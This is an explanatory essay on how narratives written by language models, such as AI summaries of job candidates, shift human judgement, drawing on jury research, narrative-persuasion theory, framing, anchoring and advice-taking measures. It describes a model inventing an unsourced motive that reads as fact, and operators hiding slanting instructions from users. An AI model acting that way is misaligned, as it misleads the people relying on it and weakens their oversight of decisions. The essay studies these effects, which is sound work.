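# How narratives written by language models shift human judgement

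## What a model-written narrative is and what it means to be influenced by one

Language models are computer programs that write text in reply to a request. People now read such text before making many kinds of judgements. A doctor may start from a model's summary of a patient's notes, and a recruiter from a model's paragraph about an applicant. Psychologists, computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers have all examined whether the text changes what people conclude, and by how much.

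Suppose a hiring manager is considering a candidate who left two jobs within a year. From the record alone, the manager would have rated the candidate 5 out of 10, and the company interviews anyone rated 6 or higher. But the manager first reads a summary written by a language model in the company's recruiting software. According to the summary, the candidate spent four years with one employer, then took two short posts in search of broader responsibility, and now wants a long-term job. The manager rates the candidate 7, which is enough for an interview.

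The dates in the summary are right, but the record gives no reason for either departure, so the model supplied a motive, which may or may not be true.

The scores are invented, but the setting is ordinary. Zoho's help page for its recruiting software, *Generating AI Summaries of Candidate Profiles*, offers the feature to recruiters who spend too long on résumés that run to several pages or follow no consistent format. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) cites an estimate that 90% of employers use some automated system to prioritise, rank or deselect candidates. That figure covers much more than written summaries, so it does not show how many managers are in this position.

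### Why the text leans

A developer trains a language model by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well which words come next in a very large body of text. People then grade the model's answers, and the developer adjusts it towards the answers they prefer. The finished model writes by adding likely text to its prompt (the text it receives), one word or piece of a word at a time. This procedure doesn't require a source for each statement. If career summaries usually give a reason for leaving a job, the model will probably give one too, even if the person's record doesn't.

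A text has a *lean* when it favours one option although more than one is defensible. The summary has a lean because it favours interviewing the candidate, when passing them over is also defensible. "Bias" is the more familiar word, but *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bias is always a deviation from some standard, and most open-ended writing has no such standard. The paper accepts the word where a law or a benchmark provides one. "Bias" would therefore be the right word if the summaries were warmer for white candidates than for black candidates with the same record, but no such standard determines how warmly to describe two short jobs.

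Murray-Rust and colleagues prefer to ask what position a model's text comes from. They describe this position as built up in layers: the training text, the later training, the standing instructions, the application around the model, and the conversation itself. Each layer could slant the manager's summary.

A model's narratives lean towards whatever is common in its training text. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), a paper on compiling specialist vocabularies, explains that models favour high-probability output, so a dominant pattern tends to appear even more often in what they write than in their training text. If most career writing treats a quick change of job as ambition, a model's summaries may do so nearly every time. Human graders can add another bias, for instance by preferring generous descriptions to blunt ones.

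Standing instructions come from whoever deploys the model. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a document on how its models should behave, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives the order of priority in it: the platform's rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* names a similar trio for the Claude models, made up of Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. In the hiring case, the software vendor is the developer or operator. It could tell the model to bring out each candidate's strengths, and the manager would probably never find out, since most platforms, as Murray-Rust and colleagues note, instruct their models to conceal such instructions. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use such instructions to compromise objectivity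 on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but this promise doesn't cover a recruiting tool that another firm builds on the same model.

The manager's wording also matters, since "Why might this person be worth an interview?" and "What should worry me here?" invite different summaries of the same record. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) separates two influences on a model's advice: the position the user brings and the position the model takes when forced to choose. Pradhan and colleagues argue that where no answer is correct, accuracy no longer applies and what matters is whose judgement the user receives. A summary that follows the manager's wording repeats the manager's first impression in better prose, while one that follows the model's position adds an outside view, usually unlabelled. They don't say which is worse in general, and a general answer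 seems hard to give. They do trace the balance between the two to training, so the vendor's choice of model partly determines it.

### Lists, narratives and recommendations

The candidate's record lists employers, job titles and dates. The summary is a *narrative*, meaning a text that selects facts, orders them and links them by cause or motive so that they suggest a conclusion.

Philosophers have long argued about what the link consists of. *Narrative Explanation* (Velleman, 2003) starts from an example by E. M. Forster. "The king died and then the queen died" reports two events in order, and adding "of grief" gives the second event a reason. Noël Carroll, whose view Velleman examines, distinguishes annals, which put events in time order, from chronicles, which do the same for a single subject, and narratives, which also need a causal connection. By that scheme, a CV is a chronicle, and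 adding "in search of wider responsibility" supplies a reason, as "of grief" does in Forster's example.

Velleman thinks stories are distinguished by their emotional effect rather than by causal links. In his account, a story starts a feeling in the audience and then resolves it. He warns that people who have settled how they feel about events may believe they understand how the events came about. The summary fits both accounts, because it gives a cause and also moves from a restless year to a happy ending in which someone wants to stay. The causal link is easier to use as a working definition, since one can check a text for it, but Velleman's warning still applies to the reader.

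Real summaries mix the list and the story. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Bias in the Tails*, their study of model-written résumé summaries. They prescribe four sentences, of which the first three may contain only facts from the résumé and the last explains how the experience fits the job. This makes the evaluation easy to find, but it does not make the first three sentences neutral, because a person or a model still chooses which facts to include. If the summary omits a candidate's four years with one employer, for example, the candidate can seem to change jobs often before the reader reaches the evaluation.

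A text can also favour one judgement without containing any evaluative sentences. *Framing Matters* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model picks out a human value relevant to a scenario, then rewrites the scenario from that angle. The model may change emphasis, tone, phrasing and the flow of sentences, but it must not add facts or recommend an option. The two departures in the candidate's year look like initiative when the account is rewritten with independence in mind, and like a risk when the value is security.

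Changing the wording of a narrative without changing its facts is harder than it sounds, though. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, illustrate the effect of wording with a physician who reads either that 70% of patients improve or that 30% experience adverse effects. They call the underlying data identical, but strictly the data differ, because a patient can fail to improve without suffering an adverse effect. The exact counterpart of the first statement is that 30% do not improve. The invented motive in the hiring summary is a larger error of the same kind, since it adds a new claim that looks like a choice of wording.

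A bare *recommendation*, such as "Interview" or "82% match", gives a conclusion without showing what led to it, whereas a narrative can lead the reader to a conclusion without stating it. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) includes this difference in a mathematical model of persuasion. In the model, framing changes the belief a person starts from, and may do so in ways that break the rules of probability. A recommendation then refines that belief according to those rules, in proportion to how informative it is. Products often combine narratives and recommendations. HR Brew's *LinkedIn's first agent, Hiring Assistant, expands availability globally after first year* (2025) describes a tool that recommends candidates and lists the skills that prompted the recommendation.

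### Influence as a difference

The manager's 7 is a *judgement*, a person's assessment of a case. The invitation to interview is a *decision*, the choice the manager makes based on that assessment, here by comparing it with a threshold of 6. Researchers often use the two words interchangeably, a practice that *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023), a study of how people read charts, aims to change. If researchers don't separate the two, they can't tell whether a poor decision came from misreading the evidence or from a poor rule for acting on it. The distinction also matters for influence, because a summary can change a judgement without changing the decision. Raising the score from 7 to 9 changes the judgement as much as raising it from 5 to 7, but only the second change affects who gets an interview.

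*Influence* is the difference between what a person judges or decides after reading a text and what that person would have judged or decided without it. For a score,

influence = score with the text − score without the text = 7 − 5 = +2.

Researchers cannot observe the second term directly, because a manager can meet a candidate for the first time only once. They have to estimate it, for example by comparing managers who saw the summary with managers who did not.

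The summary's influence also depends on how the manager would have read the record without it. The 5 is the score the manager would have given after reading with care. Suppose instead that two hundred applications were waiting, and that the manager would have noticed the two departures, missed the four steady years and given a 3. The summary's influence is then +4, and part of it comes from a true and relevant fact that the manager would have overlooked. Both figures are correct, because each compares the summary with a different way of reading the record.

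Influence in this sense is neutral. A good summary influences its readers, and so does a good reference from a former employer. Cheng and colleagues use the same kind of baseline, a decision-maker who acts only on what was available before the model's text arrived. But they compare the expected payoffs of the decisions, which shows whether the text helped, while a difference in scores shows only whether it changed anyone's judgement. Whether it did so by fair means is a separate question, and the definition of manipulation is disputed.

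### Ignored, shifted or replaced

A manager who reads the summary may *ignore* it and score the candidate from the record alone. The summary may instead *shift* the manager's judgement by some amount while the record still affects it. Or it may *replace* that judgement, so that the decision follows the model regardless of the facts of the case or the quality of the text. Some more invented scores show how these outcomes differ. In the last column, the record contains a degree that the candidate never earned, and the summary leaves it out.

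| The summary is | Favourable summary | Unfavourable summary | Favourable summary, false degree in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignored | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| shifting the judgement | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| replacing the judgement | 8 | 3 | 8 |

With a threshold of 6, both the shifted manager and the replaced manager offer an interview after the favourable summary and not after the unfavourable one, as the first two columns show. A changed decision is therefore weak evidence that the model has replaced the manager's judgement. The two managers differ only in the false degree case, which tests whether the record can still change the outcome.

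The size of the influence can also mislead in the other direction. A manager might copy the summary's view without opening the record and give this candidate an 8, the same score they would have given unaided. The influence is then zero, even though the summary has completely replaced the manager's judgement.

Responsibility for the score depends largely on how the summary affected the manager's judgement. A manager who ignores the summary is solely responsible for the score. A manager whose judgement has shifted is still responsible, though some of the reasons came from a text that nobody vouches for. If a colleague had written the summary, the manager could ask them where the "wider responsibility" came from. Murray-Rust and colleagues use the phrase "assertion without asserter" for this situation, and look for accountability in the whole arrangement of people and systems around the model.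 Where the summary has replaced the manager's judgement, the manager's name is on a decision they did not make. It seems unfair to hold only the manager responsible, and not the employer who set up the process or the vendor who configured the tool.

Human oversight depends on the same distinction, since a person can catch a model's error only if something other than the model's output can still change that person's mind. British data protection law makes a version of this a legal test. It treats a decision as solely automated, and requires extra safeguards, if no human was meaningfully involved in it. *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, distinguishes people who have real influence over a decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it, from people who simply apply the system's output.

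The ICO published its findings on recruitment in March 2026 after dealing with more than 30 employers, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's note *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that in practice they were using the tools to make them. In one of its cases, a manager has the training and access to review every candidate, but reads only the applications marked green and glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The rejections are solely automated decisions, even though a human clicked the button, while the decisions about the green candidates may well be human ones. A tool can therefore replace a manager's judgement for some candidates and not for others.

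Those tools produced scores and colours, and a narrative may make the problem harder to see. A manager who accepts a red mark without scrutiny can give little reason for it, but one who has read a paragraph can repeat its reasons fluently and in good faith, which looks much like having weighed the case. The legal test is also fairly permissive. A manager who studies the record, has full authority to disagree, and moves from 5 to 7 because of a motive the model made up has, on the face of it, been meaningfully involved.

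The hiring case leaves three questions open. Does this kind of text mostly shift people's judgements by degree, or does it determine their decisions? How can anyone measure the shift, or tell whether the text determined the decision, when the score people would have given without it cannot be observed? And since all kinds of information change minds, and often should, how does the influence of a model's narrative differ from ordinary learning and reconsidering?

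## How a story changes a judgement when the facts stay the same

The hiring manager's summary gave the same dates as the record, but the score rose because the summary connected those dates with a motive. Much of the evidence on how this works comes from research on jurors, who also judge a person from facts they have all heard.

### Jurors and the order of evidence

Witnesses at a trial rarely describe events in the order they happened. One describes the body, the next a quarrel earlier that evening, and a third the defendant's habits. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, argued that people with a lot of evidence to weigh first build a causal summary of it and then decide from that summary. Their *story model* applies this idea to juries. Jurors make a story out of the evidence, filling the gaps with general knowledge of how people behave. They learn from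 the judge what each verdict requires, then choose the verdict that best matches their story.

Suppose a man stabs another outside a bar, an hour after they quarrelled. Two stories fit these facts. In one, he went home to fetch the knife, so the stabbing looks planned and matches murder. In the other, he always carried the knife for fishing, so the stabbing may match self-defence.

In 1988 Pennington and Hastie reported an experiment in which 130 students listened to a recording of a murder trial and each gave a verdict. Everyone heard the same evidence, but the experimenters arranged each side's evidence either in the order of the events (story order) or in the order in which the witnesses had testified (witness order). They chose the order separately for the prosecution and the defence, which made four groups. The table shows the share of each group that voted guilty.

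| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Students were most likely to convict when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, and least likely when only the defence's was, a difference of 47 percentage points. With about 32 students in each group, each conviction rate is a rough estimate, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The students decided alone, while real jurors deliberate, so the result doesn't show how often the order of evidence changes the outcome of a trial.

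Pennington and Hastie found in later experiments that participants remembered the evidence equally well however easy it was to make into a story, although their verdicts differed. The order of the evidence seems to change how people interpret it rather than how much of it they remember.

In these experiments, people who judged once, at the end, behaved as the story model predicts, while people who gave a judgement after each block of evidence behaved more as if they were adjusting a running total. A manager who scores each job separately may therefore depend less on the summary's story than one who gives a single score at the end, though the experiments were about verdicts, not hiring.

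### A narrative as a likelihood

The story model explains why order matters, but it gives no way to calculate how far a particular story should move someone. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, provide one. The two economists study persuasion in which nobody reveals new facts, and the persuader only proposes a way to read the facts that the listener already has. They call such a reading a "model", but "narrative" avoids confusion with language models. Their theory needs four symbols:

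- ω is the state of the world that the manager wants to know, here whether the candidate is good or poor.
- μ₀(ω) is the *prior*, the probability that the manager gives to each state before interpreting the record.
- h is the history, meaning the facts that everyone can see. Here it is the record with its two short jobs.
- m is a narrative, and π_m(h | ω) is the *likelihood* that comes with it: how probable this record would be if the narrative were right and the state were ω.

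A narrative's *fit* is the probability of the record under that narrative, averaged over the states according to the prior:

fit(m) = π_m(h | good) × μ₀(good) + π_m(h | poor) × μ₀(poor).

The manager adopts whichever available narrative has the highest fit, and then updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

new probability of good = π_m(h | good) × μ₀(good) ÷ fit(m).

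Suppose the manager starts with a prior of 0.5 that the candidate is good, and could read the two short jobs in three ways. In the first, other firms hired the candidate into more senior jobs, which happens more often to good candidates than to poor ones. In the second, the candidate could not hold a job. In the third, which is neutral, good and poor candidates are equally likely to have such a record. The likelihoods are invented.

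| Narrative | Likelihood if good | Likelihood if poor | Fit | New probability of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Recruited upwards" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| "Could not hold a job" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | about 0.17 |
| Neutral | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

For the first row, the fit is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, and the new probability is 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

A manager who starts from the neutral reading will abandon it for either of the others, since both fit better. The probability becomes 0.75 if the summary describes recruitment and about 0.17 if it describes failure. The manager applies Bayes' rule correctly to the same record in both cases, but would probably interview the candidate only in the first.

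A story can change a judgement by making the same facts look less surprising than they do under a neutral reading. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's running example, an entrepreneur has failed twice and then succeeded three times. If the chance of success never changed, an investor with no other knowledge should give the next venture a 57% chance of succeeding. A persuader proposes that "this time is different" and that only the last three ventures count, which raises the forecast to 80%. The five results had a probability of 1.7% under the first account and 8.3% under the second, so the investor adopts the second even if the first is true.

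An invented motive for leaving a job has the same effect. It makes two short jobs look expected, so the story fits the record better even though nobody has checked the motive. A language model writes its summary after reading the record, so it can easily produce a motive that suits the dates. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume a persuader who wants something from the listener, which may not be true of a language model. But their adoption rule describes only the listener, so it should apply to any text that interprets the facts.

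Fit also limits persuasion. To make the record very informative, a narrative must make it improbable in one of the states, which lowers the fit. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that no narrative can raise the probability of a state above its prior probability divided by the fit of the listener's existing reading. For the manager with the neutral reading, this limit is 0.5 ÷ 0.20 = 2.5. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the limit has no effect in this case.

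Now suppose the manager knows that most people in this trade change jobs this often, so the record has a likelihood of 0.8 whether the candidate is good or poor. The ceiling on the manager's estimate falls to 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63, whatever story the manager reads about these dates. Knowing what an ordinary career looks like therefore limits how far a story can shift the manager's judgement.

### Do people choose the narrative that fits best?

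Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory on pairs of participants. In each pair, an "investor" and an "adviser" both saw ten years of successes and failures at an imaginary company and knew that its chief executive had changed once. The investor had to estimate the company's chance of success under the current chief executive. The adviser sent a message that stated this chance, the year of the change, and the chance of success under the previous chief executive. Only the estimate for the current chief executive affected anyone's pay, and the rest of the message was the story behind that estimate. Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low, and some if it was accurate. The investor did not know which of these incentives the adviser had.

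The investors' estimates moved in the direction that earned the adviser money, even when the investors and the adviser had the same data and knew it. In standard game theory, an investor should ignore a message from an adviser who has no extra information.

Barron and Fries tested the effect of fit directly by having investors choose between an adviser's narrative and a computer's. They kept the computer's forecast the same and varied only the narrative behind it. When the computer's narrative fitted the data well, investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the adviser's. In one round, the computer's narrative described the process that had actually produced the data, and investors still chose the adviser's 49% of the time.

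These results support the theory's claim that better-fitting narratives persuade more, but they give less support to its all-or-nothing form. Barron and Fries score fit from 0 to 1, and estimate that a 0.1 increase in fit raises the chance that a narrative is adopted by 3.2 percentage points. Under the pure theory, that chance would jump from zero to certainty as soon as one narrative fitted better than the other. In a further experiment, adding an explanation to a forecast did not, on average, bring investors closer to the forecast. Forecasts with well-fitting explanations persuaded more than those with poorly fitting ones, and a bad explanation seemed to make a forecast less persuasive than no explanation.

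Barron and Fries also tested three ways to protect investors: telling them how their adviser was paid, asking for their own estimate before the message arrived, and hiding the data from the adviser. None of these brought the average investor closer to the truth. Disclosing the adviser's pay helped against advisers who lied, but about 30% of the messages from advisers with a conflict of interest were true, and investors may have discounted those too. The finding that asking for an estimate first didn't help is discouraging for employers, because asking managers to score the record before they read the summary is an obvious remedy.

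A judgement also shifts more gradually when people combine several narratives than when they adopt only one. A strict Bayesian would keep both stories about the candidate and weight each by how well it fits the facts. If the manager trusted them equally at the start, the result would be (0.40 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.17) ÷ 0.70, or about 0.5. A manager who adopts only the better-fitting story ends at 0.75.

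The evidence is divided on whether people follow one account of the facts or combine competing accounts. In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) gave participants a signal, two accounts of how it might have arisen, and the conclusion that followed from each. Nearly half of the answers followed a single account, and a third of all answers followed the better-fitting one. Another 8% matched the Bayesian mixture of the two. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) ran a similar task with coloured balls and urns, and classified more than 60% of participants as Bayesians who mix the accounts. The analysis classified about 17% as choosing the best-fitting account, or about a third when it allowed some groups to make more errors than others.

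One difference between the experiments is that Aina and Schneider told participants what each account implied, while Qiao left them to work it out. A written summary often supplies the conclusion along with the story, as Aina and Schneider did. If this explains why the results differ, people may adopt summaries whole more often than Qiao's figures suggest, but two studies are not enough to settle it.

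Qiao also paid participants more if one particular urn turned up, which gave them a reason to hope for it. The payment raised the stated probability of that urn by 8.4 percentage points among people who chose the best fit, but by only 0.5 points among those who mixed. A manager who badly needs to fill a post may similarly hope that a candidate is suitable.

### Framing, anchoring and absorption

The narratives in all of these experiments were statements about urns or imaginary companies, with no characters and little prose. Real texts can also influence people in ways that have little to do with how well the texts explain the facts.

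*Framing* means presenting the same facts in words or an order that favours one reading. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group was told how many people would die under each programme instead of how many would be saved. Only 22% of them chose the certain programme, now described as one under which 400 people would die.

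Both groups saw the same probabilities, so the wording seems to have changed the decision without changing anyone's judgement of what would happen. A researcher who measured only probability judgements would have missed the effect. Some psychologists object that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, so the two versions would state slightly different facts. Cheng and colleagues' example of the physician has a similar problem.

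*Anchoring* occurs when a value people see first pulls their later estimate towards it. In a demonstration that Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45% when it stopped at 65. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory does not account for this effect, because a random number is equally likely whatever the true percentage is, and so should not change beliefs.

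One explanation for anchoring is that people recall facts that support the anchor when they consider whether it could be right. A summary that opens with "a strong candidate for interview" may lead people to do the same, and so may an AI agent that names one option before the others. The size of the effect may differ, though, when the anchor is an option rather than a number.

Absorption in a story is a third route. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) call it *transportation*, a state in which a story takes up the reader's attention, feelings and mental imagery. One of their stories was about a psychiatric patient who kills a child in a shopping centre. Readers who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to those the story implied and noticed fewer false notes in the text. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. A four-sentence CV summary is unlikely to absorb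 anyone that much, but a long case history might.

Hamby, Krause-Galoni and colleagues (2026) report in *How storytelling modality affects transportation and storyteller persuasion* that telling a story also moves the storyteller's own evaluations in the direction of the story. A manager who uses the summary's words to defend the candidate to a colleague may therefore become more convinced.

### Stories also help people understand

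Stories can still be useful to managers. A patient who can't interpret a test result will probably ignore it, but can use it once a doctor explains what it means. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's *Online Appendix* divides the effect of persuasion into two parts. The *information component* is what the listener would gain by moving from their own reading of the facts to the true one. The *framing component* is the further change from hearing the persuader's narrative instead of the true one. A listener whose own reading is poor can gain overall, even from a slanted story.

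In the hiring case, if the likelihoods for "recruited upwards" are correct, then 0.75 is the right answer and a manager who stayed at 0.5 ignored evidence. If the neutral reading is correct, the same shift of 0.25 is an error.

Preferring stories that fit the facts is sensible, but people tend to forget that the storyteller saw the facts first. Schwartzstein and Sunderam discuss the management book *Good to Great*, for which Jim Collins picked 11 companies after 15 years of exceptional share performance and then looked for what they had in common. On the data available to Collins, the story that these companies had made a leap was 8 times as likely as the story that nothing about them had changed. Over nearly twenty more years, the companies did slightly worse than the market, and with those years included, the leap became the less likely story. The later results could test the story because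 Collins had not seen them when he wrote it. The hiring manager could test a candidate's story in the same way by calling a former employer.

Gehring (2025) found that political narratives improved people's memory of the characters but not of the objective facts. Reading a single narrative changed people's beliefs about a character, but was not enough to change their support for particular policies.

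### When a second story arrives

Suppose the manager has adopted "recruited upwards", and a colleague then suggests that the candidate could not hold a job. Under the pure theory, the manager stays at 0.75, because the colleague's story has a fit of 0.30 and "recruited upwards" has a fit of 0.40. A manager who mixes the two stories goes back to about 0.5, so the objection cancels the summary's effect.

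The colleague could look for a story that fits better, perhaps that poor candidates usually have records like this and good ones seldom do, with likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2. That story has a fit of 0.50 and lowers the probability that the candidate is good to 0.20. A defender of the candidate could answer with a story in which the likelihoods are 0.9 for good candidates and 0.3 for poor ones. This has a fit of 0.60 and brings the probability back to 0.75. Each reply has to make the record less surprising than the last, and a less surprising record can move beliefs less. The contest ends with a story in which every candidate has a record like this. The likelihood is then 1 for good and poor candidates alike, the fit is 1, and the probability returns to the prior of 0.5.

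Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that when persuaders with opposite aims can propose any narrative they like, the only stable outcome is that their audience effectively ignores the evidence that is open to interpretation. In their version of a trial, the jury reaches the verdict it would have reached without that evidence. A rival story can therefore protect people from a slanted one and still leave them worse informed, because they may stop using useful evidence.

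Pennington and Hastie's results seem to roughly match the cancelling that this theory predicts: 59% of the students convicted when both sides presented their evidence in story order, and 63% when neither side did. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also cite research on political framing in which equally strong opposing frames cancel out. In Barron and Fries's experiment, advisers who competed against a well-fitting narrative sent better-fitting narratives themselves and made less biased claims.

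The two stories cancel out only if the listener weighs them together. If the first has already become the listener's starting belief, the second has to overcome it. In an example from Schwartzstein and Sunderam, a prosecutor speaks first and persuades the jury so thoroughly that no later reading of the evidence can win an acquittal. The manager who reads the software's summary before the record is in a similar position to the jury, and may never hear a second story.

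## Measuring how far a judgement moves, and whether it was replaced

Researchers have two ways to estimate the score a manager would have given without the summary. They ask people for a score before and after reading the text, or they give the text to some people at random and compare their scores with those of people who never saw it. Either method gives a figure for the influence, but readers who behaved quite differently can produce the same figure.

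### Weight on advice

Psychologists who study advice mostly ask twice. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* describes their usual experiment, the judge–advisor system. One person estimates a quantity, such as the calories in a food or the distance between two cities, then sees somebody else's estimate and gives a final answer. Since all three values are numbers, researchers can calculate the *weight on advice*, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers:

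weight on advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first).

Suppose a manager scores a candidate 40 out of 100, sees that the software's score is 60, and changes the 40 to 48. The weight given to the software's score is (48 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the manager kept the first score, and 1 means the manager adopted the software's. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, report that the weight usually averages 0.2 to 0.3 in advice experiments, so people generally trust their own estimate more than the advice.

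The formula is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. A manager who starts at 59, sees advice of 60 and settles on 62 has a weight of 3. If the manager's first estimate matches the software's exactly, the weight is undefined, although the agreement may well make the manager more confident.

The weight people give to advice also depends on how far it is from their own estimate. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed an experiment by Schultze and colleagues in which people estimated distances between European capitals. Participants discounted advice that was very similar to their own estimate or very different from it. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes an earlier study with several advisers, in which people seemed to drop the opinions furthest from their own and average the rest. A weight of 0.4 on advice 5 points away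 is therefore hard to compare with the same weight on advice 30 points away.

A further difficulty with narratives is that a summary of a candidate often contains no score. One workaround is to have other people score the candidate from the summary alone and treat their average score as the advice.

### The same average from different readers

An average weight of 0.4 means that people moved two-fifths of the way towards the advice on average, but possibly no individual moved by that amount. The table shows three invented groups of 100 managers, who all start at 40 and see a score of 60.

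| What the managers do | Average weight | Average final score | Managers who end above 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 move to 48 | 0.4 | 48 | 0 |
| 40 adopt the 60, and 60 stay at 40 | 0.4 | 48 | 40 |
| 20 adopt the 60, 40 move to 50, and 40 stay at 40 | 0.4 | 48 | 20 |

This is the mixture problem. The average is the same in each row, so it can't show whether advice moves everyone's answer part of the way or replaces some people's answers and doesn't affect the rest. The difference matters if the company interviews candidates who score above 55, because the advice then changes no decisions in the first group and 40 in the second.

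Individual weights do cluster in this way. According to Himmelstein and Budescu, the psychologists Soll and Larrick pointed out in 2009 that the distribution typically has three peaks, one at 0, one at 1 and one in between. Some people choose between their own estimate and the advice, while others average the two. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model advice-taking in two steps. A person first declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise, and only someone who compromises then settles how far to move. In this model,

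average weight = share who adopt + (share who compromise × their average weight).

For the last row of the table, that is 0.2 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4.

Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to an experiment by Logg and colleagues, who had found that people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person. The extra weight came from the model's first step, because both lay people and experts were more likely to adopt the algorithm's answer outright. This raised the average weight, which can look like stronger persuasion, but people who compromised did not account for the increase.

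Outright adoption still seems to be uncommon in this kind of experiment. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues fitted the two-step model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common strategy and full adoption was fairly rare, though the studies varied a lot, and in some of them people declined advice more often than they compromised. This is decent evidence that numerical advice mostly shifts judgements partway rather than replacing them. It may not apply to the hiring manager, who reads the summary first and never writes down an estimate to compromise with.

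A weight of 1 doesn't prove replacement either. The manager may have gone back to the record, found something that supported the software's score, and agreed with it. A single case is also weak evidence about a person, since the same manager may adopt one score and reject the next.

### Flip rates

Many decisions have no scale to move along, because a manager either interviews a candidate or doesn't. For these, researchers can make the model lean towards each option in turn and calculate the *flip rate*:

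flip rate = share who choose A when the model leans towards A − share who choose A when it leans towards B.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial in which a coin flip set the lean of an analyst's AI agent. The analysts agreed with the lean 86% of the time, and the flip rate was 72 percentage points. The two figures describe the same result. In a symmetrical design, 86% choose A when the agent leans towards A and 14% choose A when it leans towards B, so the flip rate is 86 − 14 = 72. The calculation still works if A is more popular, provided the lean falls on each option equally often. If 95% follow a lean towards A and 77% follow a lean towards B, average agreement is 86%. In that case 23% choose A despite a lean towards B, so the flip rate is 95 − 23 = 72.

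The flip rate is lower than the agreement because some decisions match the model's lean by chance. If nobody reacts against the lean, 72 decisions in 100 follow it, 14 go to A regardless and 14 go to B regardless. Whichever way the model leans, 14 of the 28 fixed decisions match it, which brings agreement to 86 in 100.

When the direction a narrative leans isn't randomly assigned, people's agreement with it is weak evidence that it influenced them. If 80% of managers would interview a candidate anyway and the software recommends an interview, 80% will agree with the recommendation even if nobody reads it.

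The flip rate compares two leans with each other, so it doesn't quite measure the influence of reading a text compared with reading none. If half the people would choose A without any model, a flip rate of 72 points means that each lean moved the share choosing A by about 36 points on average. A high flip rate is also compatible with fairly weak influence over each person, because someone who finds two options almost equally good needs only a slight push. A flip rate of 72 points would be much more alarming if one of the options were plainly bad.

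### Small shifts at a threshold

A small shift in scores can also change many decisions when people compare each score with a cut-off. Suppose candidates' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, and the company interviews everyone above 55. About 31% of candidates get an interview. If favourable summaries raise every score by two points, about 38% do.

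Two points is a fifth of a standard deviation, which most psychologists would call a small effect, yet the company now holds nearly a quarter more interviews. The extra interviews all go to the roughly 7% of candidates whose unaided scores were between 53 and 55. With a cut-off of 70, the same two points would raise the share of candidates accepted from 2.3% to 3.6%, an increase of more than half.

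The acceptance rate can also fail to show the summaries' influence. If summaries raise half the scores by two points and lower the other half by two, the company still interviews about 31% of candidates, although about 7% of the decisions have changed.

Acceptance rates can also fail to distinguish a small shift in every score from a large shift in a few. If the summaries raise one score in ten by 20 points and leave the rest unchanged, the average rise is again two points, and the company interviews 37% of candidates, almost the same as the 38% from a uniform shift. But now a candidate whose record deserved a 36 can get an interview. To tell these situations apart, a researcher has to look at which candidates the managers accept, not just how many.

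### Telling right advice from wrong

Where a correct answer exists, researchers can ask whether people follow the model selectively. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates two things that affect how often they follow it. *Sensitivity* is how well a person tells right advice from wrong. The *criterion* describes how ready the person is to follow advice of either kind. If H is the share of right advice that a person follows and F is the share of wrong advice,

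sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. A lower criterion means a greater readiness to follow.

A manager who follows 84% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice has a sensitivity of 1 − 0 = 1 and a criterion of −0.5. A colleague who follows 98% of right advice and 84% of wrong advice has the same sensitivity, 2 − 1 = 1, but a criterion of −1.5. The colleague relies on the software far more but is no worse at telling its right advice from its wrong advice.

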